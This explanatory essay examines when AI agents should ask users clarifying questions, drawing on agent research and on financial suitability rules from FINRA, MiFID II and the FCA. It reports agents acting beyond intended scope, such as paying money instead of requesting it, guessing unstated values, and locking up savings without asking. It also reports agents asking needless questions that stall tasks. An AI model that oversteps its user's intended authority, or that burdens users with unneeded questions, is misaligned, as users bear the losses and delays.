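# When an AI agent should stop and ask what its user wants before acting

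## The decision to ask or to act

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a flight, editing code or paying a bill, by acting on other systems. Most agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can take instructions in ordinary language. People leave things out of such instructions. Often the omission makes no difference, but sometimes whether the result is useful depends on what was left out. The agent has to judge whether the omission matters before it does something that nobody can undo. It can act on its best reading of the request, or it can stop and ask.

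*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes how an agent usually works. The model reads the request, picks a tool (a function such as "send money" or "search calendar"), fills in the details and reads the result. It repeats these steps until it finishes the task or asks the user a question. An agent may act on a mistake before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person reads it. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to request $30 from an acquaintance, and the agent pays the acquaintance $30 instead.

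An agent's principal is the person it acts for, usually the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word more broadly to include businesses that build products on Claude. It distinguishes principals from other people whose interests the agent should consider. For example, an agent negotiating a price for someone should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but does not represent them.

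Human agents have always had to work from incomplete instructions, and the law has a standard for what they may do. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, allows an agent to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever else is necessary to achieve the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. The casebook's example is an instruction to fix some brakes, which raises the questions of whether the agent may order the parts and whether the agent may open a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

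### A request with something missing

Suppose a user tells an agent to move $20,000 from a current account into an account that earns more. The agent finds a one-year fixed deposit with a penalty for early withdrawal, and an easy-access account that pays a lower rate but allows withdrawals on any day. The user hasn't said whether they may need the money within months. The fixed deposit is the better choice if they won't, but probably the worse one if they have a tuition bill due in April, so the agent should ask before moving the money.

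Access to the cash would then be a constraint, something the principal needs the agent to respect whether or not they stated it, like a deadline or a budget. The request is also underspecified, meaning that even with all the available context, it fits several courses of action, and the principal would care which one the agent chose.

The context matters because, as She and colleagues point out, underspecification differs from ambiguity, which is a property of the words. The phrase "an account that earns more" is clear, but it doesn't give the agent enough information to act. If the user had mentioned last week that they keep a separate emergency fund, the same words might have been enough. The clause about indifference matters too, since every request leaves something open. If two easy-access accounts had the same rate and terms, the user wouldn't care which one the agent picked. *Uncertainty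 Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) turns this into an instruction for the model to consider whether a real user would be content with any valid option, or more likely has a specific intent they failed to communicate. That is the right test, but the model has to apply it using its own idea of what users are like, which may be wrong.

### Why people leave things out

One reason users leave things out is that they assume the agent already knows them. A saver who has talked for a year about buying a house may assume that whoever handles their money knows about the plan. Askell and colleagues use the term "background desiderata" for the most basic of these assumptions, standards so obvious to users that they might not mention them even if asked to spell out their goals. For example, a programmer would be startled to get code back in a different language. An agent that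 asks "is there anything else I should know?" will not learn about these standards.

People also fail to foresee the choices that will come up. The saver may not know that higher rates tend to come with limits on withdrawals, and the question of access arises only once somebody looks at what the banks offer. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. They studied the logs of three junior researchers who spent two weeks using an agent that searches the literature and writes long reports. When a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, they compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version added information. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer (some lacked more than one). Three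 people are a very small sample, and these shares are weak evidence about bank customers. But Wen and colleagues chose junior researchers because people with limited knowledge of a field may struggle to say exactly what they need, and a saver who has never compared deposits is in a similar position.

Some preferences do not exist until the agent shows the user something. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of shopping and travel tasks for testing agents, calls these triggered preferences. For example, a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes realises they want them when the agent mentions a shoe that has them. No direct question could have revealed that preference beforehand. The tasks also include preferences the user would compromise on and preferences that nothing on the market can meet. A saver who wants the fixed-deposit rate with instant access may have a preference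 of the last kind, and the agent needs to tell them so before they can say whether they would give up the rate or the access.

Some users leave out more of what they want than others. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 different users who gave the same tasks to agents working in a web browser. When an agent did worse than it had with the original, complete instruction, the cause was a requirement the user never mentioned in 22.9% of cases for older users and 6.2% for experts. Because a model played the users, the gap may partly reflect how the model portrays older people. If real users show the same gap, those who leave out the most may also be the least likely to notice when an agent guesses wrong.

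### What the agent can do

The agent has five options for handling the savings request: ask the user, look up the answer, state an assumption and go on, take a reversible step, or decline.

Asking is the most direct way to find out what a user wants. A question such as "Might you need any of this money in the next twelve months?" takes a few seconds to read, but *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the time the person takes to answer, and the delay while the task waits.

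An agent doesn't have to ask the user if it can look the answer up. It might search the calendar, or find in old statements that the user paid a tuition bill last April. In Wang and colleagues' model, each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should give up and ask. It can also keep searching while it waits for a reply, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues assume that whatever a search finds is correct. That is optimistic when the question is about the user's savings, because last April's tuition bill may have been the final one.

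The agent can also open the fixed deposit and report that it assumed the user would not need the money for a year. This helps only if the user reads the note while they can still reverse the transfer cheaply. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and compared runs in which the agent stated an assumption with runs in which it did not notice anything missing. In three of four conditions, the answers with stated assumptions lost more quality. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the serious gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong, so the result does not show that stating assumptions does harm.

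A reversible step is often better. The agent could put the $20,000 in the easy-access account today, tell the user about the fixed deposit, and move the money there if the user prefers it. If the agent guessed wrong, the user loses a little interest. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a user's correction also gives the agent information, and that asking first often gains nothing when mistakes are easy to correct. Reversing a transfer to the fixed deposit, however, would mean paying the penalty. The agent can also safely do work that does not depend on the answer, such as comparing rates or filling in forms, or prepare a draft for the user to review.

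Declining means leaving the money where it is and explaining why. It makes sense when the agent cannot reach the user and every available step would be hard to undo. But Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and here declining leaves the $20,000 earning very little.

### Which question, and to whom

A clarifying question asks about a goal, a preference or a constraint before the agent goes on. A confirmation request asks for a yes or no to an action the agent has already chosen, such as "Shall I put $20,000 in the one-year deposit?" A user who has never heard of withdrawal penalties may say yes, and the agent still won't know whether they need the money for tuition in April. If the request spells out the penalty, the user may think to mention the tuition bill, but they have to make the connection themselves. Confirmation is good at catching other mistakes,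 such as a wrong amount or sending a payment when the user wanted to request one. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a confirmation that company policy requires as part of acting, not as clarification.

Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that confuse not knowing what the user wants with not knowing facts about the world. They give the example of an airline customer who wants a later flight. One agent asks the customer about everything, including a ticket number it could have found in the booking system, and the task stalls. Another looks everything up, never finds out what "later" means to this customer, and books the wrong flight. The agent that succeeds asks about the preference and looks up the rest. They also classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and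 found that 89.1% of the information needs concerned the world and 10.9% the user. The split will differ elsewhere, because customer service involves many records and policies. A count of steps also doesn't measure harm, since one misread wish can spoil a task in which the agent got every fact right.

In practice, whether an agent should ask its user depends on who or what can supply the answer. In the savings case, the interest rates and the penalty are facts about the world, so the agent should read the bank's terms instead of quizzing the user. It should ask the user whether they want the money within reach. But an agent can also find evidence of a user's wishes in calendars and emails, and only the user knows some facts about the world, such as that their employer is about to cut jobs.

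Li and colleagues have their agent settle doubts about the user's goal before it looks up information, because what it needs to look up may depend on the goal. With savings, the agent may have to look things up first, because it has no reason to ask about withdrawals until it has read the deposit's terms.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An agent over-asks when the answer is not worth the user's attention and the delay. *LHAW* (2026), a framework for testing agents on long tasks with details removed, lists three signs of over-asking: repeating a question, asking about something the task already states, and asking many questions for little improvement. When someone runs several agents at once, Wang and colleagues note, a question that one agent could have answered itself may also hold up another agent's question that only the person can answer.

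Agents often ask needless questions. Li, Cao and colleagues logged 609 questions from nine recent models, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. When they forced one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on website tasks with complete instructions fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user answered with constraints that the instruction did not contain. The tasks were scored against the original instruction, so part of the drop may come from the agent following those added constraints.

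Under-asking is failing to ask when the answer would have been worth the trouble of asking. Here too the principal bears the consequences, such as the withdrawal penalty or the wrong flight. In the law of agency, the Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) held that when an agent adopts a reasonable reading of the instructions other than the one the principal intended, the principal, not the agent, must bear any resulting loss. This rule protects the agent only if its reading was reasonable, and it is debatable whether it is reasonable to lock up someone's savings for a year without asking first.

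A needless question annoys the user immediately, but the user may not notice for months that the agent should have asked one. In tests by Wen and colleagues, agents usually went ahead without any sign that they had noticed the gap in the request. Their reports fitted the original question less well, though their citations stayed about as accurate as before. In a study by Li, Cao and colleagues, simulated users believed at delivery that 56% of the failed website tasks had succeeded. When shown what had actually changed on the site, they still believed this of 27%. More reasoning does not solve the problem by itself, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. Agents in everyday use do stop to ask, however. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions,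 and according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

Three older lines of work bear on when an agent should stop and ask. Assistance games are models in which a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows at the start, and they explain why a machine that is meant to help has a reason to ask. Preference elicitation is the study of how to learn what someone prefers by choosing which questions to ask them. It offers a way to estimate the value of a question, called its value of information, as the expected gain from acting after the answer instead of before it. In finance, suitability rules require a recommendation to fit the client's circumstances and aims, and they list what an adviser should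 find out first, including how soon the client may need the money.

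## What financial advisers must know before they recommend

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, has two rules about knowing a client. Rule 2090, the know-your-customer rule, requires a firm to use reasonable diligence to learn the essential facts about every customer when it opens an account and for as long as it keeps one, even if it never recommends anything. (This is different from the identity checks against money laundering that banks call by the same name.) The essential facts include what the firm needs to service the account, any special instructions for handling it, and who may act for the customer. Rule 2111, the suitability rule, applies when a broker recommends a security or an investment strategy.

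The broker then needs a reasonable basis, drawn from the customer's investment profile, to believe that the recommendation suits this customer. The factors listed in FINRA's *Suitability* are age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. A broker who does not understand the customer violates the rule, so one who asks nothing and recommends a fund violates it even if the fund happens to suit the customer. It would be sensible to judge agents the same way, since one lucky guess about a tuition bill is poor evidence about the next guess.

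Under Supplementary Material .04 of FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a broker may recommend something only with "sufficient information about the customer to have a reasonable basis to believe" that it is suitable. The broker does not need complete information, but must try to learn each of the nine factors unless there is a reasonable basis, "documented with specificity", for believing that factor is irrelevant to the customer. FINRA's FAQ on the rule gives two examples. Age is irrelevant when the customer is a company, and liquidity needs are irrelevant when the firm will recommend only securities that are easy to sell.

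The liquidity example applies well to agents because whether a question is needed depends on the options under consideration. An agent needs the date of the tuition bill once it considers the fixed deposit, but not while it is choosing among easy-access accounts. Firms have some freedom over how much they record about why a recommendation was suitable. Rule 2111 explicitly requires documentation only when they decide not to seek some piece of information, and they may record the reason once for a whole category of customers. A developer could similarly have an agent log each question it considered but didn't ask, so that the user can check the log when a task goes wrong.

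Since June 2020, FINRA's Rule 2111 has not covered brokers' recommendations to retail customers, meaning people who use them mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Those recommendations now come under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, which keeps the same nine factors in the customer's profile, along with anything else the customer discloses, but raises the standard. A broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, must reasonably believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given the profile and the product's risks, rewards and costs, and must not put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. Because the profile is the same, FINRA's answers about Rule 2111 are still a useful guide to what a broker should do when information is missing or makes no sense.

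### When answers are missing or doubtful

FINRA normally expects a broker only to ask the customer for information. The broker doesn't have to investigate and may generally rely on the customer's answers. The broker also doesn't have to ask whether there is anything else the firm should know, though FINRA considers it better practice to gather as much relevant information as possible before recommending anything.

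Some customers refuse to answer a question, for instance because they don't want to reveal what they hold at another firm. The broker then can't assume an answer, but may still recommend something if the rest of the profile provides a reasonable basis. In effect, a refusal narrows the choice to products that would be suitable whatever the answer is. If the saver ignores the question about needing cash, an agent following this rule could not assume that the money is free for a year, but it could still use the easy-access account. This is stricter than letting an agent state an assumption and go on, since a broker could not meet the rule by writing "I assumed you have no other investments" at the foot of a recommendation.

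FINRA also says a broker may not be able to rely on a customer's answers alone if the customer shows clear signs of diminished capacity, if there are other "red flags" that the information is wrong, or if the broker's questions were so confusing or misleading that they made the answers unreliable. An agent makes this last mistake if it asks a saver about "liquidity needs", gets a puzzled "none, I think", and locks up the money.

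A customer's investment objectives may also look inconsistent, as when a saver wants both the fixed-deposit rate and withdrawals on any day. The firm should then clarify what the customer intends and, if necessary, reconcile the objectives or decide how to handle the difference. Customers may also have different aims for different accounts, and a firm can't use a factor from one account's profile to justify a recommendation for another. Agents that remember past conversations are prone to this mistake. A user's past choice to lock up a holiday fund doesn't establish whether they would lock up the $20,000.

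### Three levels of duty in the European Union and Britain

European law sorts investment services into three levels, according to how much of the decision the firm makes for the client. The scheme comes from Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, titled *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness and reporting to clients*. The United Kingdom kept the scheme after leaving the EU, and the British version is in the Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Chapter 9A covers suitability, chapter 9 covers suitability for some business outside MiFID, and chapter 10A covers services that involve no advice.

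Firms have the heaviest duties when they give investment advice or manage a portfolio by trading for the client at their own discretion. They must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. Article 54 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565, *Assessment of suitability and suitability reports*, requires enough information to judge whether a transaction meets those objectives and whether the client could bear and understand the financial risks. Where relevant, the firm must also learn how long the client wants to hold the investment and what regular financial commitments they have. A firm that doesn't obtain the required information must not recommend anything. Guidance in the FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)* adds that the firm may not be permitted to decide to trade either.

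This is closer than it sounds to FINRA's more lenient position, which lets a broker make a recommendation despite a gap in the profile, because the amount of information that counts as necessary varies. Under the *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, a firm may need more information for complex or risky products than for simple ones, and more for advice on a whole portfolio than on a small part of it. If the client may find a product hard to sell later, the firm needs to know how long the client is prepared to hold it. Firms usually need more information from inexperienced or potentially vulnerable clients, such as some older people. This fits the finding by Li, Cao and colleagues that simulated older users left out more of what mattered than experts did. ESMA says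 the standard of suitability stays the same even when a firm collects less information.

A lighter duty applies when the firm gives no advice but the client wants to buy something complicated, such as a contract for difference (a bet on how an asset's price will move). The firm then has to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, but not their finances or plans. It uses the answers to judge whether the product is "appropriate", meaning roughly that the client can understand the risks. If the product seems inappropriate, or the client doesn't give enough information, the firm must warn them. Under the FCA's *COBS 10A.3 Warning the client*, the client may still ask to go ahead, and the firm decides whether to do so based on the circumstances. It must record the warning, the request and its decision. Walker Morris' *Day v Forex Capital Markets*, a law firm's guide to an English case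 about these checks, adds that the firm selling the product should consider the client's vulnerability when making that decision. The firm may also infer a client's knowledge from their trading experience instead of relying on a quiz.

A firm can carry out a simple order without asking the client anything if the product is uncomplicated, such as listed shares or an ordinary bond, and the client initiated the order. The firm must also comply with its duties on conflicts of interest, and must have told the client clearly that it won't assess whether the product is appropriate and that they lose that protection.

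Clients who don't want to answer questions can thus move to a lower level. Under the FCA's guidance, if a client hasn't provided enough information for advice but asks the firm to arrange the deal anyway, the firm should get written confirmation of the instructions. It must still bear in mind the client's best interests and any duty to check appropriateness. It also may not encourage clients to withhold information. An agent could likewise open the fixed deposit if the user declines to answer its questions and clearly tells it to go ahead, but it should not encourage the user to skip the questions to finish the task quickly.

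### Automated advice and the form of questions

Firms already offer robo-advice, in which software asks the client these questions and uses the answers to recommend products or make trades. ESMA's definition covers any automated or semi-automated system that deals with the client, so it seems to include a firm's AI agent. Under Article 54, the firm remains fully responsible when such a system recommends a product or decides to trade.

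Much of ESMA's guidance on robo-advice is meant to make up for the lack of a human adviser who could notice when a client is confused by a question. Firms should tell clients how far humans are involved, whether and how they can reach one, and what information the system uses. They should also explain that clients' answers will directly affect what the system recommends or buys. The questionnaire should offer explanations or examples where clients need them and flag inconsistent answers to either the client or staff. ESMA thinks clients may be more likely to overestimate their knowledge when they answer a machine. Firms must keep testing the algorithm, and they should have procedures for suspending the advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable.

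ESMA is generally wary of asking people to assess themselves. Firms should ask about clients' income and debts rather than whether they have enough money to invest, and how large a loss they would accept over a given period rather than whether they feel comfortable with risk. (By the same reasoning, an agent would do better to ask a saver which large payments they expect this year than whether they mind locking money away.) Each question should cover one topic, and the layout should not steer the client towards an answer. Firms should generally not let clients skip questions, particularly about their finances. They should also compare the answers and contact the client about any important contradiction, such as little experience combined with an aggressive attitude to risk.

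A firm may fill in some answers from the client's past transactions if the information is objective and reliable and the client can correct it. British rules on insurance-based investments go further and forbid a firm from asking again for certain information it already has. This is one of the few places where suitability rules restrict unnecessary questions.

ESMA also tells firms not to make clients confirm that a product is suitable, because judging that is the firm's job. An agent likewise can't pass that job to the saver by asking for confirmation.

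ESMA does permit at least one default. If a client doesn't answer when a firm asks whether they want their investments to meet environmental or social criteria, the firm may treat them as neutral and recommend products with or without those features. But the firm considers these preferences only after it has assessed the client's experience, finances and other objectives, so the default affects only the choice among products that are already suitable. A similar limit seems right for agents, which should use a default only to choose among options they have already found acceptable.

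### The savings request at each level

The MiFID suitability rules cover structured deposits, whose return depends on something like a share index, but not ordinary bank deposits. The three levels can still help with the $20,000, because what the agent needs to know depends on how much the user has already decided.

| What the user asks for | Closest level | What the agent needs to know | If the user doesn't answer |
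|---|---|---|---|
| Any account that earns more | Advice or portfolio management | When the user may need the cash, and what payments they expect | Leave out the fixed deposit |
| A particular one-year deposit | Order with an appropriateness check | Whether the user understands the withdrawal penalty | Warn the user, then decide whether to go ahead |
| A particular easy-access account | Simple execution | Nothing about the user's plans | Go ahead, if the user knows the agent is not checking the fit |

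The original request belongs in the top row, because the agent picks the product. FINRA's guidance on liquidity needs fits this request closely. It defines them as the extent to which a customer wants or needs to be able to turn an investment into cash quickly and easily, without a significant loss, cost or penalty. FINRA distinguishes this from the time horizon, since someone who is investing for decades may still want cash for unexpected expenses. An agent that asked how long the user plans to save would therefore not learn whether they might need to withdraw money sooner.

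The middle row shows a weakness in the scheme. The user may understand the penalty but have forgotten about the bill in April, and a check on knowledge and experience would not catch that. A firm at this level has no duty to ask about the bill, but an agent that has seen last year's payment in the user's statements should mention it, since a reminder takes one sentence.

A deposit with an early-withdrawal penalty may not always belong in the middle row. Article 25 allows simple execution for structured deposits unless their structure makes it hard for the client to understand the risk of return or the cost of leaving early. A penalty of ninety days' interest is easy to understand, but one that depends on market rates at the time of withdrawal may not be.

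### How far an agent resembles an adviser

Many requests to agents are orders. Someone who tells an agent to buy a seat on the 9:15 train has not asked for advice, and the agent doesn't need to know why they are travelling. But agents often make part of the choice themselves. FINRA's principle is that a broker who makes trades for a customer without informing them has implicitly recommended those trades, so the suitability rule applies. By that reasoning, an agent that picks a one-year deposit and opens it has recommended it, even if it gave no advice. A request can also be part order and part delegation. If the user names the bank but leaves the term to the agent, the agent needs to know enough to choose the term.

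In portfolio management, the client and the firm agree on a strategy at the start, so the firm can avoid asking before every trade. ESMA lets the firm judge later trades against that strategy if the agreement is detailed enough. In the UK, the agreement must also list the types of transaction the manager may make and any that the client prohibits. An agent that pays bills or moves savings every month could work the same way, but its agreement with the user would have to cover its steps taken together as well as each one alone. A broker who controls an account must consider whether a series of trades is excessive, even if each trade was suitable. An agent that switched accounts every time a slightly better rate appeared would raise the same concern.

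The comparison is weaker for deciding what to find out. Brokers sell a limited range of products, so a regulator could name nine factors in advance. An agent may book a flight and then edit a database, and no list of useful length would cover both. Some preferences, like the shopper's wish for carbon-fibre plates, don't exist until the user sees the options. Developers could write lists for common tasks such as travel bookings, but elsewhere the agent has to work out what matters, and it can apply the sufficiency test only to factors it has thought of.

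Users may also have less patience than an adviser's clients. A client may fill in a long questionnaire once and update it now and then, and the firm can use the answers for years of decisions about large sums. ESMA can expect firms to insist on answers because clients can't get the service without them. A user who had to answer a dozen questions before buying a pair of shoes would probably give up, or answer carelessly and leave the agent with bad information. Suitability rules set a threshold for acting, but they offer little help in deciding whether one more question is worth the user's time, because firms break them by knowing too little and hardly ever by asking too much.

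Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board of how AI could change retail finance. Long questionnaires can be only part of the reason, and cost is probably a larger one. Britain now also has targeted support, in which a firm suggests products designed for a group of consumers in similar circumstances instead of assessing each person fully. The FCA exempts this service from chapter 9A. An agent could similarly use defaults for a type of user on small tasks and ask questions only when the stakes are higher.

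### Whether advisers use the answers

Rules about asking clients questions assume that advisers will use the answers. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) examined whether Canadian advisers did. According to Alpha Architect's 2017 summary, also titled *Retail Financial Advice*, the records covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients between 1999 and 2012. They included each client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge, so the researchers could check whether clients with different characteristics held different portfolios.

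Foerster and colleagues found that advisers mostly put clients into similar portfolios, whatever their risk preferences and stage of life. The adviser's own portfolio predicted the client's well, even after accounting for the client's characteristics. The average client paid more than 2.7% a year in fees, which offset all of the extra return they could expect from the greater risk that advisers led them to take.

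The adviser still mattered when *Retail Financial Advice*, the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, controlled for everything that stays constant about each investor. This control addresses the possibility that clients choose advisers who think as they do, so that their portfolios reflect tastes the records missed. The client's adviser explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk, and in the preference for domestic investments, than all the client characteristics together. The records show that advisers can have a client's answers on file and make little use of them, but they are Canadian and end in 2012, so they can't show how firms behave under MiFID II or Regulation Best Interest.

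An AI agent could fail in the same way. It might ask the saver about the next twelve months, receive a clear answer, and open the account it would have chosen anyway. Its idea of a typical saver would then shape its choice, as the adviser's own portfolio shaped the recommendation. A developer can check for this by changing the saver's answer and seeing whether the agent's action changes.

Clients may still gain from advice that is not tailored to them. Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues (2018), in *Financial Advisors and Risk-Taking*, used a regulatory change that restricted the supply of advisers everywhere in Canada except Quebec. They estimated that having an adviser makes people more likely to invest in the stock market and reduces how much they keep in cash accounts. They also found that clients become more willing to take risks the longer they stay with an adviser. The risk tolerance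 that an adviser records in a client's profile after ten years therefore partly reflects the adviser's influence. An agent that works for someone for a long time may also influence their preferences, so it should be careful about treating their later answers as independent evidence of what they want.

### Proposals to make AI agents fiduciaries

A fiduciary has a legal duty to act loyally in another person's interests, as a lawyer does for a client. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes a similar duty for conversational AI agents, which may currently favour an advertiser over the user without the user knowing. An agent would act in good faith for its user and protect their private information. It would disclose conflicts of interest, or decline to answer if a conflict was serious enough. It would also admit when it was unsure and gently challenge the user's impulses. The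 legal scholar Jack Balkin had earlier argued that companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries". Erickson bases the duty on design instead, arguing that companies take on an adviser's responsibilities because they build these systems to seem like attentive advisers.

Erickson considers the objection that an AI system is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. One reply is that a hammer doesn't simulate a personal relationship or offer guidance on every part of someone's life. Another is that the duty of loyalty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the agents. The second reply is more convincing, and financial law already holds a firm responsible for what its robo-adviser recommends.

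Critics may also call the idea unworkable. Erickson answers that law firms and medical offices could once have made the same complaint, and that the industry has the money to comply. That is persuasive for protecting privacy and disclosing conflicts of interest, but less so for the duty to act in the user's best interests. Doctors and lawyers have professional standards for deciding what a competent person would have done, and a general-purpose agent has none for most of its tasks.

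Another objection is that an agent that put the user's interests first might limit the user's freedom, for example by refusing to help someone choose a vape. Erickson would let the agent refuse egregious requests and otherwise give the information with a warning, as a responsible adviser might. Where to draw the line would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or gradual, and whether it affects others. Erickson accepts that this will take careful judgment in each context.

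The proposal is mainly about loyalty, which does not solve the problem of missing information. A perfectly loyal agent could still lock up the tuition money because it never asked about it. Erickson says little about how much an agent must find out before it acts. One suggestion is that the agent could ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation, but users soon learn to dismiss repeated questions of this kind.

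### What regulators have said about AI agents

In the United States, existing rules still apply to firms that use AI agents. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists, among other risks, that agents may exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". The word "intended" is important because an agent that opens the fixed deposit has followed the words of the request, but may have done something the user never meant to authorise. FINRA suggests that firms consider where a human should oversee an agent, but doesn't discuss when the agent should ask the customer a question.

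In the January 2026 post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, senior FINRA official Ruppert observes that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge that human employees have. A human broker might guess that a client with a seventeen-year-old child will soon have fees to pay, and ask about them. Ruppert also says that some firms were beginning to explore agents that place trades. The post creates no new requirements.

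FINRA's advice became more specific in December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, describes the safeguards FINRA suggests for the coming year, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. An agent within these limits could compare deposits and prepare the transfer, but a person would have to move the money. That person might catch a mistake before it became expensive, but only if they knew about the tuition bill or thought to ask.

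In Britain, Mills describes human roles that range from operating AI as a tool, through approving actions it has prepared, to observing while it acts continuously within agreed limits. As AI takes on more, the hard questions shift from accuracy to consent, accountability and redress. Mills considers the existing regulatory framework sound overall, but recommends that the FCA adapt it as systems become more autonomous. Mills also estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, which makes the savings example a national problem. If enough consumers handed their savings to agents, those agents might move money continuously between accounts, which could in theory change the rates and products banks offer.

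Many people already use AI that may fall outside these rules. Mills reports that one in five British adults are open to letting AI make decisions for them, and that about 26% trust financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. Few realise that they will have no formal route to recourse if the advice is bad. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA planned to review within three to six months which activities its rules should cover, and to publish examples of good and poor practice. For now, if an investor asks an authorised firm's agent and a general-purpose assistant for the same help, it may be that only the firm has a legal duty to learn about the investor's circumstances first.

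## Finding what a request leaves out

A broker can check FINRA's list of nine factors for blanks. An agent without such a list has to infer what is missing by looking at the request, the tools it can use and what it already knows about the user.

### Kinds of gap, and how much they matter

*LHAW* examined 33 office tasks, noted which missing details made agents fail or act in different ways, and sorted those details into four rough categories.

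| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example from *LHAW* | In the savings request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", without a reader or a length | Whether the user wants the highest rate or just a better one |
| Constraint | The limits and rules to respect | "Book a reasonable flight", without a budget | Whether the cash must stay within reach |
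| Input | Which file, account or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", without a location | Which of two current accounts to draw on |
| Context | Background that an insider would have | "Send the report to the team", without saying which team | That a partner's rent also comes out of the current account |

The four headings overlap (the missing team could equally count as an input), but an agent can use them as a checklist when it reads a request.

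An agent can't tell whether a gap matters just from the kind of gap it is. To find out, *LHAW* deletes a detail from a complete task, has agents attempt what remains several times, and compares how the attempts end. The gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, as when the agent must save a payroll file under a name that nobody could guess. It is divergent if some attempts succeed but they don't all end the same way. This could happen if a folder held attendance records for both April and May and the agent sometimes opened the right one. The gap is benign if the agent reliably gets the task right anyway. In one benign case, the full task was to write a job description for a newly graduated software engineer, and agents still succeeded when the request no longer named the job.

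Sometimes deleting a detail from a request leaves a different but complete task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", nothing looks missing. *LHAW* filters these cases out of its test set, but a real user can omit the same kind of detail, and an agent that sees only the request has no way to notice.

To choose which details to delete from a request, *LHAW* uses a language model to score each one from 0 to 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would ruin the task) and guessability (whether the agent could recover it). A detail's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). An output filename that nobody could guess gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, while an equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. An agent could rank the details missing from its own request in the same way, but it would not have the trials that *LHAW*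 uses to check the model's estimates.

The developers made 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, where agents work with many connected tools, five models on average solved 96% of the complete tasks within three attempts and 44% of the incomplete ones. When they could question a simulated user, they solved 73% of the incomplete tasks. On office tasks, they solved 66% of the complete tasks, 30% of the incomplete ones, and 37% of the incomplete ones when they could ask. On software repairs, the figures were 91%, 73% and 79%. The developers chose how many of the gaps would be critical to the outcome (half on MCP-Atlas), so the size of the drop doesn't show how often everyday requests fail. The agents that could ask also had the advantage of being told in their instructions that the task might lack critical information.

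Vague details hurt performance more than missing ones. In a check with one model on the office tasks, the success rate was 29.6% when *LHAW* deleted a detail and 19.2% when it replaced the detail with something vague, such as "a specific shade of blue" for a colour code. An agent may notice that a detail is missing but guess confidently at the meaning of a vague phrase such as "an account that earns more".

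### Tracing each value to its source

An agent can find gaps in a request by listing the parameters of the tool it is about to use, such as an amount and a recipient, and checking where each value came from. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, checks whether the user explicitly stated each value, with exceptions for defaults and obvious inferences. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that would have failed this check. A user asked it to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company, and the agent assumed Apple. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the agent added that too but left Apple on the list.

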